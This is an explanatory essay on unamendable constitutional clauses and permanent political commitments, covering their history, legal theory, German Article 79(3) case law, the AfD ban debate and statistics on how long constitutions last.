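# Eternity clauses and other permanent political commitments: how they have ended, and whether AI enforcement could make them last

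## What is an eternity clause, and why would anyone write one?

An eternity clause, or unamendable clause, is a constitutional provision that forbids amending a named rule or principle. For example, Article 89 of the French *Constitution of October 4, 1958* ends with the sentence "The republican form of government shall not be the object of any amendment." The rest of the article sets out how to amend everything else. The president or members of parliament propose a bill, both houses pass it in identical terms, and the voters approve it in a referendum. A government bill can skip the referendum if the president sends it to the two houses sitting together, where it needs three-fifths of the votes cast. The French can use these procedures to change the length of a president's term or the powers of a court, but not to restore the monarchy, even if every deputy and voter wanted to.

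Permanent political commitments also exist outside constitutions. Rulers have issued edicts for all time, states have signed treaties of perpetual peace, and provinces have joined unions whose founders called them permanent. The people who make these commitments will be dead for most of the time they are meant to last, so they have to rely on others to enforce them, such as judges who strike down a forbidden law, officials who refuse to carry it out, and soldiers who stay loyal to the old text. AI systems might one day interpret the commitments, detect breaches and compel compliance instead. Whether that would make the commitments last longer depends a good deal on how past ones have ended.

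### From a simple majority to no majority at all

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Richard Albert, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, ranks degrees of entrenchment on a five-step scale. Ordinary statutes are at the bottom, because a simple majority can repeal them. Next come statutes that a legislature can repeal only with a special majority, and then the ordinary articles of a constitution, which may need both a supermajority in parliament and the agreement of the provinces to change. The fourth step is for articles that a constitution makes harder to amend than the rest. Maryland's 1776 constitution, for example, let the assembly change most provisions by passing the same bill twice with an election in between, but required two-thirds of all the members in each chamber for any change affecting the privileges of the state's Eastern Shore. Rules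 at the top of the scale have no procedure for changing them.

A large enough coalition can change a provision with weaker protection, but even a unanimous vote cannot lawfully change one protected by an eternity clause. The difference can be smaller in practice than in law. The US Constitution allows a state to lose its equal vote in the Senate only if that state consents, and it is hard to imagine a state consenting.

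Eternity clauses protect many different things. ConstitutionNet, a guidance site for people who write constitutions, lists the structure of the state, human rights, minority rights and religion among the usual subjects, along with narrow points such as presidential terms. Some clauses protect only a constitution's principles or "spirit", as Norway's has since 1814, and ConstitutionNet warns that nobody can then be sure what remains open to change. A few clauses, though not the French one, also protect themselves from amendment, so that a parliament cannot simply delete the ban and then make the change it prohibited.

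### The first modern clauses

Royal laws and colonial charters had been declared unalterable long before, but the modern history starts in New Jersey on 2 July 1776. The delegates there wrote a constitution in five days and thought of it as temporary, according to the New Jersey State Archives' *Documentary Treasures*, but it stayed in force for sixty-eight years. It had no amendment procedure, but before taking a seat, every legislator had to swear not to assent to any law that would repeal annual elections, trial by jury, or two articles that guaranteed freedom of worship and ruled out an established church. This protection depended on each member's conscience. The whole charter would be void if the colonies reconciled with Britain; otherwise it was "to remain firm and inviolable."

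Delaware followed in September with a clause closer to the present form. Its legislature could amend most of the constitution by large majorities, but could not change the declaration of rights, the name of the state, its own division into two chambers or the separation of church and state. The surviving records do not mention the clause, so the delegates' reasons for it are unknown.

The timing still makes sense. People who believe that God or ancient custom gave them their basic law have little use for an amendment procedure. Americans in 1776 held that the people make the basic law, from which it seemed to follow that the people may change it. Some states required a new convention for every change. Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina took the more convenient course of letting the sitting legislature do it, which revived a worry the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel had raised in 1758. Legislators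 get their authority from the constitution, so he questioned how they could change it without undermining that authority. An unamendable clause was a partial answer, because it let the legislature change some parts of the constitution but not others.

### The amending power and the constituent power

Vattel's worry and much of the later argument rest on a distinction between the amending power and the constituent power. The amending power is the power a constitution grants to change its text by a set procedure. The constituent power is the people's power to make a constitution in the first place. The French cleric Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès gave the distinction its classic form in his pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* He held that the nation exists before any constitution and is the source of all of them. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that the nation could be bound by rules it had made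 for its own delegates.

While drafting the constitution of 1791, the French National Assembly disagreed about how hard it should be to change. Some deputies said the assembly had no right to limit the nation's power to change its mind. Others wanted a text that would be hard to change, because the whole project looked fragile. Antoine Barnave proposed a compromise that treated total and partial changes differently. He said that the nation had the right to replace the whole constitution, and that no text could foresee or control this. He considered changing particular articles a lesser act, which a constitution could limit.

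*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) turns Barnave's compromise into a theory of delegation. On this view, a parliament that amends the constitution acts as an agent or trustee of the people and has to keep to the terms of the trust. When two rules of equal rank conflict, lawyers normally prefer the later one, but an eternity clause outranks a later amendment because the clause comes from the people as constitution-makers and the amendment comes only from their agent. The clause binds only that agent, however, so it lasts only until the people make a new constitution without it, which they remain free to do.

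Not everyone accepts that the power to amend a constitution ranks below the power to found one. American constitutional thinkers have tended to treat amendment as an exercise of the people's own highest power. This view has some merit, because amendments can reshape every other branch of government and produce constitutional law, just as a founding convention does. If the two powers are the same, an eternity clause is an attempt by an earlier majority to outrank a later one of equal standing, with no obvious right to do so. The jurist Ferdinand Regelsberger went further and denied that any law can be unchangeable. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen took a position that has held up better than most. As Roznai reports it, Kelsen thought a rule can validly declare itself unamendable, but the declaration will not save the rule once it has lost its effect.

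Kelsen's remark matters because "the people can always start again" sounds like a statement of fact, but in this literature it is a statement of right. Roznai himself grants that the constituent power needs some form of representation, so somebody has to call the convention and somebody has to speak for everyone else. Drafters can also try to deny the right. Albert reads Mexico's constitution as ruling out its own replacement, even after a popular revolution. Whether a people can in fact start again depends on whether the police, army and civil service let them. Up to now the right and the ability have been difficult to separate, because the officers who would have to break up a convention are also citizens and may want one.

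### Four motives

The best-known explanation for self-imposed limits comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has himself tied to the mast. On this account, a constitution protects a people against its own predictable bad moments. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes an early version from the philosopher Spinoza, who compared the fundamental laws of a state to a king's permanent decrees. A wise king tells his judges to ignore him if he later commands something against the established law, just as Ulysses told his comrades to ignore his pleas. In Spinoza's version, Ulysses stays bound mainly because his crew refuses to untie him.

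Elster had been a leading advocate of the self-binding view but came to doubt it. In his *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but nearer the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the ears of the rowers. Most of the people an eternity clause binds are like those rowers, because they had no part in drafting it. Many were not yet born, which is why critics complain of rule by the dead.

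If drafters mainly bind others, one good reason to do so is to reassure someone who is afraid. Suppose a rebel movement is deciding whether to lay down its arms. The government promises it a share of power, and may well mean it, but once the weapons are gone a later majority could take everything back. Making the promise unamendable gives the rebels more reason to trust it. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity Clauses in Post-Conflict and Post-Authoritarian Constitution-Making*, finds that drafters in such settings often make the fundamentals of the political deal unamendable to protect hard-won agreements. These clauses can also protect the powerful. Her chapter *Eternity in Post-Conflict Constitutions* lists insulating political and military elites among their functions, along with securing turnover at elections and signalling respect for international norms.

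Other clauses are responses to a country's past. French republicans added their ban on abolishing the republic in 1884, after more than a decade of quarrels with the monarchists. West Germany's drafters were responding to the Nazi seizure of power, and many post-communist states of the 1990s were responding to one-party rule. Such clauses are partly meant to announce that a period has ended. That can be valuable even if they provide little legal protection, since publicly declaring what a state regards as non-negotiable may influence what politicians dare to propose.

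Those who control the drafting of a constitution may also use an eternity clause to try to put their own programme out of reach of the next election. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a left-wing revolution, protected fifteen principles from amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. Romania's clause protects the official language and the "national" and "unitary" character of the state. In *Unamendability and Exclusion* (2018), Suteu argues that it made a nationalist project central to an otherwise liberal constitution and closed off reasonable disagreement about what the country is. The crudest example is Albania, whose republic, founded in 1925, had an unamendable clause protecting republican government. Three years later President Ahmet Zogu made himself king, and his new constitution made the monarchy unamendable instead.

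Albert sorts the clauses by what they do to the state rather than by these motives. *Preservative* entrenchment keeps an existing feature in place, such as federalism or secularism. *Transformational* entrenchment guarantees something new to the state, typically a set of rights that an earlier regime denied. *Reconciliatory* entrenchment settles a conflict between former enemies, for example through an amnesty that no later parliament may withdraw. A clause's type does not indicate whether it is benign. Romania's language clause and a clause that protects a king are both preservative.

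### How a permanent commitment stops binding

There are six ways to escape an eternity clause, however firm its wording. A hypothetical republic has a constitution with an Article 9, "The state shall keep no standing army", and an Article 80, "Article 9 may not be amended."

- Reinterpretation: the supreme court rules that a gendarmerie of 40,000 men with tanks is not an army.
- Two-step amendment: parliament repeals Article 80 in March and Article 9 in April.
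- Replacement: the voters elect a convention, which writes a new constitution without either article.
- Lawful exit: a province leaves under the constitution's own secession procedure and raises regiments as a separate state.
- Open disregard: the government recruits an army, nobody stops it, and both articles stay in the printed text.
- Overthrow: a militia seizes the capital and declares the constitution void.

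Some real cases fall between these routes. A convention that meets with a militia outside the door is somewhere between replacement and overthrow, and a brazen enough court ruling is hard to tell from disregard. The routes differ in whose cooperation they need. Reinterpretation needs judges, while a two-step amendment needs legislators and judges who allow it. Replacement works only if officials start obeying the new text, open disregard requires a great many people to do nothing, and an overthrow usually succeeds when the soldiers on the other side don't resist.

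A commitment can have one of four outcomes. It is *kept* if it remains in force and those in power act on it. It is *revised* if they change it openly, through a legally recognised procedure, and some of it still binds. It is *evaded* if its wording remains in place but the government does what it was meant to prevent. It is *abandoned* if it no longer binds anyone.

The route out of an eternity clause does not determine whether the commitment is kept, revised or abandoned. The imaginary parliament abandoned its commitment by deleting Article 9, but it could have used the same two steps to revise it, for example by permitting a small force for disaster relief. Replacing a constitution can even leave a commitment in place, as when French drafters carried the republican clause into the new constitutions of 1946 and 1958. A rule may also survive for a century simply because nobody with power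 wanted to break it, so a kept commitment is not necessarily evidence that the clause had any effect.

A perpetual treaty raises the same problem between states, which have fewer tools to deal with it because there is usually no court above them with police to enforce its rulings. The parties can rewrite or end the treaty whenever they all agree, so the problem arises when only one wants to leave. Suppose one kingdom promises another's ships free passage through a strait for ever. Two generations later, its ministers may decide that a steamer is not a ship within the meaning of the treaty, or they may start charging tolls. They may send a denunciation, the formal notice by which a state leaves a treaty, whether or not the text allows for one. Or a larger neighbour may annex the kingdom and end its promise.

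## What does Germany's Article 79(3) forbid, and has it held?

The best-known eternity clause is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which became West Germany's constitution in 1949 and has applied to the whole country since 1990. Amending the Basic Law normally requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Article 79(3) protects a few subjects from amendment by any majority.

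### What the clause covers

The clause protects the division of the country into states (*Länder*), the states' participation "in principle" in federal legislation, and the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Parliament can amend Articles 2 to 19, which contain freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, property and most of the other basic rights, by the usual two-thirds majority, and has done so several times. People often misremember the clause as protecting Articles 1 *to* 20, which would make the whole catalogue of basic rights unamendable.

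Under Article 79(3), no majority may abolish the states altogether, but the article does not protect any particular state or border. Three states in the south-west merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952, and Berlin and Brandenburg would have merged too if Brandenburg's voters had not rejected the plan in a 1996 referendum. The states' role in legislation is defined about as loosely. A 2006 reform cut the number of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent, and most constitutional lawyers think parliament could replace the Bundesrat with a different kind of chamber if the states kept a real say.

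Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, commits the German people to human rights, and makes the basic rights in the articles that follow binding on every branch of the state. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2004), mostly rejected the argument that this reference to the other rights brings them all under the eternity clause. It treated Article 79(3) as an exception that judges must read narrowly, and held that parliament may restrict or even abolish a basic right by amendment, provided the principles of Articles 1 and 20 survive. Human dignity is the only basic right the clause protects as such, and it protects the others only as far as an order based on dignity requires them.

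Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state and derives all state power from the people. It requires parliament to follow the constitution, and officials and courts to follow the law. Its fourth paragraph gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish this order, if no other remedy is available. Parliament added that paragraph only in 1968, and many scholars conclude that it is not permanent, because otherwise any two-thirds majority could make its own ideas permanent by adding them to Article 20.

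### Weimar and the mask of legality

The Weimar Constitution of 1919 allowed two-thirds majorities to amend it and listed no exceptions. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary, saw no limit on what such a majority could change. Carl Schmitt argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution could not include the power to destroy it, but few of his colleagues agreed. The parliaments of the period also regularly used two-thirds majorities to pass laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text.

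The Enabling Act of March 1933 was a law of this kind. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, stormtroopers stood in the hall, and only the 94 Social Democrats present voted against the act. But it had passed with a two-thirds majority, which helped the government greatly because judges and civil servants who had sworn to uphold the constitution could tell themselves that they were still doing so.

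The list in Article 79(3) protects what its drafters had seen the Nazi government destroy. *Ewigkeitsklausel* (2023), a legal lexicon entry published by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), explains that stripping the states of their power was one of the first things the Nazis did, and that they went on to violate human dignity on an unprecedented scale.

Ten of the new German states had already written unamendable clauses into their constitutions in 1946 and 1947. Three of them, including Saxony-Anhalt, were in the Soviet zone, where Liberals and Christian Democrats still had some influence. East Germany's government dissolved those three states in 1952, which ended their unamendable clauses.

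So the council that wrote the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949 had little reason to expect much from an eternity clause. Thomas Dehler, who became the Federal Republic's first justice minister, told his colleagues that the clause would not stop a slide back into dictatorship. He wanted to deny the next dictatorship its "mask of legality", so that no revolutionary could claim to have set the constitution aside lawfully. That aim is much more modest than the name "eternity clause" suggests. It also relies on officials and soldiers caring whether an order is lawful, as Spinoza's version of the Ulysses story relied on the crew.

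### Wiretaps and bugged homes

The first big case challenged a 1968 amendment to Article 10, which protects the secrecy of letters and calls. The two largest parties, governing together, had passed the amendment. It let the authorities monitor people without ever telling them, in order to protect the state or the democratic order, and allowed a body appointed by parliament to review the surveillance in place of the courts. The state of Hesse and a group of lawyers argued that this violated the principles of Articles 1 and 20.

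In December 1970 the court upheld the amendment. It said Article 79(3) was meant to stop a majority from using the formal amendment procedure to abolish the constitutional order and legalise a totalitarian regime. On this view, Parliament does not "affect" a principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it for a special situation for plainly appropriate reasons. The court also read two conditions into the amendment that were not in its text. The authorities had to tell people about the surveillance afterwards, once doing so no longer endangered its purpose, and the reviewing body had to be independent and about as effective as a court. The court struck down the part of the accompanying statute that ruled out telling people even when it would do no harm.

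Judges Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp dissented. They pointed out that "affect" is a weaker word than "abolish", and argued that the clause should also protect the constitution against gradual decay. In their view, a state that secretly listens to people and denies them access to a court treats them as objects, which human dignity forbids. Much of the later argument about Article 79(3) is about whether it covers such gradual decay or only coups. If it covers only coups, an ordinary democratic government will almost never violate it.

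The next case was about microphones in people's homes. Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats proposed an amendment to Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, and it became law in March 1998. It allowed the police to bug a home where a suspect was probably staying, if specific facts pointed to a particularly serious crime and other methods were unlikely to work. Normally three judges had to approve the warrant.

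The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) recognised a core of private life that the state may never enter, however serious the crime. The core includes a suspect's conversations with a spouse about their feelings, but not a conversation about a robbery they committed. The police may not listen if they are likely to hear something from the core. If they hear it by accident, they must stop listening, delete the recording and make no use of it.

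The new Article 13 contained none of these limits, so the complainants could reasonably have expected to win. But the court upheld the amendment by reading it together with the rest of the Basic Law. It reasoned that parliament does not have to repeat every existing rule when it changes one, so an amendment that permits bugging permits only bugging that respects human dignity. The court did find several provisions of the ordinary statute unconstitutional, because they let the police listen to suspects who were alone with their closest relatives, gave no adequate instruction to stop listening or delete recordings, and covered crimes that were not serious enough.

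In its first headnote, the court declared the amendment compatible with Article 79(3). Even reference works get this wrong, including bpb, which describes the amendment as unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed listening in on intimate life. Under either account, the police must stop listening when they pick up intimate life. But the amendment remains in the Basic Law, and Article 13 does not state when the police must stop.

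Judges Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt would have annulled the amendment. They thought it wrong to rescue a constitutional amendment by supplying limits that parliament had left out, because Article 79(3) is meant to test what parliament actually wrote. They wanted a strict and unyielding reading of the clause, and warned that the country was no longer resisting the beginnings of something but its bitter end.

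Miller (2017), in *A Pantomime of Privacy*, finds a similar pattern in the court's rulings on ordinary surveillance laws. The court usually lets an intrusive power stand once parliament has added detailed safeguards, and Miller thinks the result falls well short of a right to be left alone. Judges who dissented in a 2016 case on the federal police made the opposite complaint, that the court was deciding too much security policy itself. The two criticisms are compatible, because a court can extensively rewrite the details of a law while still allowing the power it creates.

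### How much can Germany hand over to Europe?

The court read the clause far more broadly in 2009. Members of the Bundestag, including the Bavarian conservative Peter Gauweiler and the Left Party's parliamentary group, had challenged the law approving the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union new powers. Since 1992, Article 23 of the Basic Law has applied Article 79(3) to changes in the EU treaties, so the judges had to determine whether the treaty left enough for German voters to decide.

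Germany's Constitutional Court approved the Lisbon Treaty but ruled the accompanying statute unconstitutional because it gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat too little say in later transfers of power. Parliament passed a stronger version within three months. All eight judges agreed on the result. One did not accept the reasoning, but none published a dissent.

People remember the ruling for its reasoning. The court held that the principle of democracy in Article 20 obliges Germany to keep substantial control over criminal law, the police and the army, taxes and spending, social policy, and culturally sensitive matters such as schools and family law. It also concluded that Germany could not join a European federal state by amending the Basic Law, because only the people could take that step, by adopting a new constitution. Critics replied that this particular list does not follow from the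 text of Article 20 or from any general theory of democracy. The court had also read "principles" narrowly when the German parliament wanted to bug homes, but read it broadly when parliament wanted to transfer powers to Brussels.

The contrast has some justification. A later Bundestag can repeal a bugging power by itself, but to get a power back from the EU, Germany needs the agreement of the other members or has to leave the union. A court that worries about irreversible changes therefore has better reason to be strict about transfers to the EU. Still, much depends on the judges, since the same few words supported both approaches.

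The Federal Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3), although parliament has passed more than sixty amending laws since 1949. In 1991 the court upheld an amendment that prevented the return of land seized in the Soviet zone between 1945 and 1949. In 1996 it upheld one that severely restricted the right to asylum, and added that parliament could have abolished that right completely. The clause has mattered because the court uses it to attach conditions to amendments, and then enforces those conditions against ordinary statutes.

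### Two open doors

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the subjects it protects. Read literally, it leaves parliament free to amend the constitution in two steps, first deleting the clause and then changing what it protected. bpb says parliament obviously may not change or delete the clause, because the clause would then be pointless, and most German constitutional lawyers agree. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on inferring a rule from what the drafters must have wanted, and people in other countries also disagree about whether such inferences are sound. No Bundestag has tried a two-step amendment, so the court has not had to rule on one.

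The drafters also provided for the Basic Law's replacement. They regarded it as a stopgap until Germany was reunited, and under the original wording of its last provision, Article 146, it would lapse on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect. In 1990 East Germany joined the existing federation, and nobody wrote a new constitution. Parliament could have deleted Article 146 as obsolete, but it kept the article and added a phrase recording that the Basic Law now applied to the entire German people.

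For this reason the political scientist Michael Hein, who has catalogued entrenchment clauses in national constitutions since 1776, no longer classes Article 79(3) as an absolute ban but as a constraint, which makes some changes harder than others but not impossible. A two-thirds vote in parliament cannot remove the protection of dignity or democracy, but the Basic Law allows the people to replace the whole constitution. This arrangement resembles Barnave's compromise of 1791.

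The procedure for using Article 146 is less clear. The article does not specify a body to draft the new constitution or a majority to adopt it, and it does not explicitly require a referendum. Some lawyers think parliament would first have to create a procedure by amending the Basic Law, which would again take two-thirds in both chambers. Others think the article no longer has any practical effect. The Lisbon judgment treated it as usable, describing it as the route into a European federal state. But the court expressly left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind even the people when they adopt a new constitution in legal continuity with the old one. A government with a friendly court and a majority at a referendum might therefore be able to replace the Basic Law through Article 146 without having to overcome Article 79(3).

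### Stopping a party before it has the votes

An eternity clause applies only when somebody tries to pass an amendment, but the Basic Law also lets the state act earlier, against a party that might one day propose one. Under Article 21(2), the Constitutional Court can ban parties that, judging by their aims or their supporters' behaviour, seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can apply for a ban. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the court has banned two parties in 75 years, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

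In 2017 the court refused to ban the far-right NPD. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) describes how the judges changed the test in that case. A ban now also requires weighty evidence that the party could achieve its unconstitutional aims, and the NPD was too small. The court also narrowed the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, whereas Article 79(3) also protects the republic and the federal system. Constitutional monarchies and centralised states can be free democracies too, so the court will not ban a party for wanting a king or the abolition of the federal states. In principle, a German party may therefore campaign for a change that no parliament could lawfully make.

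After the ruling, parliament amended Article 21 so that the court could cut off public money to parties with unconstitutional aims and no prospect of success. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* reports that some lawyers suspected the amendment itself violated Article 79(3), since treating parties unequally may breach the principle of democracy. In January 2024 the court rejected that objection too, and excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, from state funding for six years.

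The current argument is about the AfD, a far-right party too large to claim, as the NPD could, that it is insignificant. It came second in the federal election of February 2025, with about a fifth of the vote. In Saxony-Anhalt it won 43.8% in September 2026, short of an absolute majority (*Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, news.de). The next month the state parliament elected an AfD member, Tobias Rausch, as its speaker, a first for the far right in any German state parliament since the Second World War, according to DW's *Germany's far-right AfD makes history again in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The party's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, is standing for election on 8 December, and MOZ's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) describes the outcome as completely open.

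Supporters of banning the AfD rely on the principles that Article 79(3) protects. In August 2026 at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter accusing the party of policies that violate human dignity and democracy, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, propose narrower proceedings against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on its branches in four eastern states. Gaugele's *Entscheidung in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reported in early December that Federal Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig wants the government to examine the case for a ban systematically.

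Opponents doubt that a ban would work or that it would be democratic. Correctiv quotes the Hessian premier Boris Rhein, who warns that a case could take years and still fail, and the Bavarian leader Markus Söder, who fears making the party a martyr. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the hurdles very high. In a May 2026 poll, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one. The 2017 test adds to the democratic objection, because the court will not ban a party too weak to succeed. It can therefore act only once a ban would deprive many voters, perhaps millions, of the party they chose.

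### Did it work, or did nobody try?

On one reading of the record, the clause has worked. After more than seventy-five years, Germany is still a federal democracy under the rule of law. Parliament has often changed the Basic Law without touching the protected principles, and its lawyers draft amendments with Article 79(3) in mind. The 2004 judgment gave people in their own homes protection that parliament had not written into Article 13. The number of annulments is a poor measure of whether the clause deters, because a rule that everybody respected would never lead to one.

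The other reading is that nobody has seriously tested the clause. No party that wanted to end democracy has come near two-thirds of the Bundestag. Every amendment the court examined had the support of mainstream parties, and the judges upheld them all. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands stayed democratic over the same period without an eternity clause, so it is hard to give Germany's clause much of the credit for the survival of its democracy.

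The most important question here is whether the clause could hold against a large majority determined to break it. The second reading fits better on that question, since Germany has had no such case. Dehler's own claim, that officials would find it harder to serve a dictatorship without legal cover, also remains untested. The first reading is right on a smaller point. Article 79(3) has given judges a reason to impose conditions on governments that were willing to obey them, and those conditions changed what the police were allowed to do.

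The AfD's rise has not yet tested Article 79(3). With 152 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the party cannot amend the Basic Law, but it can help block amendments. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag hurried through a change to the borrowing rules because the AfD and the Left would together hold more than a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block amendments. An AfD premier in Saxony-Anhalt would control a police force, schools and four of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, and could do a great deal with them without proposing any amendment. The Basic Law has a separate remedy for a state that defies federal law, federal coercion under Article 37, which no federal government has ever used.

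An attack on the clause would more likely start with the judges who interpret it. In December 2024 parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's size, its two chambers and the judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, partly in response to what governments in Hungary and Poland had done to their courts. But the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected remains in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in the Bundestag could repeal.

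## How common are unamendable clauses, and how long do constitutions last?

Michael Hein's dataset covers 860 written national constitutions from 1776 to the end of 2015, presumably every one that an independent state adopted in that time. About four in five of those still in force then had an entrenchment clause of some kind. Absolute bans on amendment are less common, because Hein also counts temporary or conditional bans and clauses that only make amendment harder. Greece's clause bars every amendment until five years after the last one, and one in Luxembourg barred changes to the Grand Duke's powers while a regent was in charge. Many others only make certain articles harder to amend, as Maryland did for those on its Eastern Shore.

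In Hein's separate figures for Europe and post-communist Central Asia, 16 of the 57 constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had only an absolute ban on certain amendments, 19 had only a clause that made amendment harder, and three had both. Nineteen constitutions, a third of the total, therefore had an eternity clause in the strict sense. Hein excludes Germany from this group because of an interpretation of Article 146, and someone who disagrees with that interpretation would count 20.

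Roznai found that drafters included an unamendable provision in 17% of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those written between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those written between 1989 and 2013. These figures don't measure how many countries have such a provision today, because they count a constitution that lasted four years the same as one still in force.

The most up-to-date source is the Comparative Constitutions Project, an American research project that collects and codes constitutional texts. Its chronology, in *CCP Data*, now runs to 2025. For each constitution, the project's coders ask whether any part is unamendable and, if so, which, according to *Unamendable provisions*, a page on the project's public website, Constitute. The page doesn't give the total number of constitutions with such provisions. The coders look only for bans stated expressly in the text, so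 their data leave out the limits that judges in India and elsewhere have found in constitutions that don't mention any.

### Mostly promises not to bring back a king

Eternity clauses most often protect the republican form of government. In Europe, 22 constitutions between 1798 and 2015 made it unamendable. The main model was the French clause of 1884. Portugal, Turkey, Greece and Italy copied it after getting rid of their monarchies, and so did all the African countries that became independent from France. After 1989, eleven post-communist countries adopted eternity clauses. These typically protected the republic, basic rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sometimes national independence or the welfare state. Drafters somewhere have entrenched almost every kind of constitutional rule, if we also count clauses that only make amendment harder.

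Republican clauses are common, which makes the record of eternity clauses look better than it otherwise might. Few politicians in Senegal or Italy want a king, so the republican clauses there would probably survive even if nobody enforced them. A clause that limits what a sitting president can do faces a much harder test.

*Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (Garoupa and Botelho, 2021) found no clear trade-off between making a constitution hard to amend and limiting what an amendment may change, as eternity clauses do. It scored the rules of 37 countries on both measures as they stood in 2018, covering the then 28 members of the European Union and nine of their neighbours. Seventeen countries, including Sweden, Poland and Spain, had almost no limits on what an amendment may change. Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Norway, Portugal, Romania and Turkey had the most. Germany and Cyprus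 scored high on both measures and Iceland scored low on both, so drafters who favour entrenchment may simply use more of both kinds, rather than using eternity clauses to make up for an easy procedure.

### Half are gone by age eighteen

An eternity clause lapses with its constitution unless the next drafters copy it, so its survival depends partly on how long constitutions last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tried to trace every constitution of every independent state since 1789 except the United Kingdom. Of the 792 it found, new constitutions had replaced 518 by 2006, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

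In this study, a constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. A change counts as an amendment, however large, if it follows the constitution's own amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it doesn't. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because the delegates in Philadelphia ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. The rule gives some odd results. For example, South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. But the rule usually separates small changes from large ones. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced.

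By one estimate, half of all constitutions end within 18 years, about 7% end within two years, and 19% last at least 50. Constitutions in Western Europe last 32 years on average, compared with 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. At the time of that estimate, the Dominican Republic had gone through 29 constitutions and Haiti 24, together about 7% of the world total.

Constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since, but there are large regional differences. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at Liverpool, finds that countries in Western Europe, North America, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania have written new constitutions much less often since 1945.

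These numbers would have satisfied Thomas Jefferson, who wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years because he calculated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

### From nineteen years to a million

Jefferson's figure is close enough to the real median for a rough calculation. Suppose a constitution still in force has the same chance of ending each year, and call this chance, the hazard rate, *h*. Its chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *h*, and its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If half of all constitutions are gone after 19 years, then (1 − *h*)^19 = 0.5, so *h* is about 3.6%. At that rate, about 2.6% survive a century.

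The same formula gives the yearly rate that a constitution would need for an even chance of lasting any given time.

| Even chance of lasting | Highest yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 19 years | 3.6% |
| 100 years | 0.69% |
| 1,000 years | 0.069% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.00007% |

The rate in the last row is about fifty thousand times lower than in the first. It has to cover the combined risk from every cause, including lost wars, coups, revolutions, hostile judges and loss of interest. Even a total risk of one in a million per year would be too high.

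Elkins and colleagues found that a constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at around ages 10 and 35 and falls as it approaches 50. Elkins's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) compares this pattern with divorce, since couples and drafters both expect their agreements to last indefinitely and are often wrong.

Older constitutions might be safer for two reasons. They may grow stronger with age, as citizens learn what the text requires and build their political habits around it. Or the weak ones may end early, leaving mostly strong ones among the old. For example, if half of all constitutions had a constant 10% risk of ending each year and the other half had a constant 1% risk, the average risk would start at 5.5%. After fifty years, nearly all the weak ones would be gone and the average risk among the survivors would be about 1.1%, although no constitution had become any safer. About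 18% of the original group would survive a century, compared with 0.3% if every constitution had faced a 5.5% risk throughout. Applying one constant rate to all constitutions can therefore badly underestimate how many reach old age.

The calculation also assumes that constitutions end independently of one another, but a world war or the collapse of an empire can end a dozen at once. There is little data beyond the first fifty years because so few constitutions last that long, though Sweden's lasted 165 years before it was replaced in 1974.

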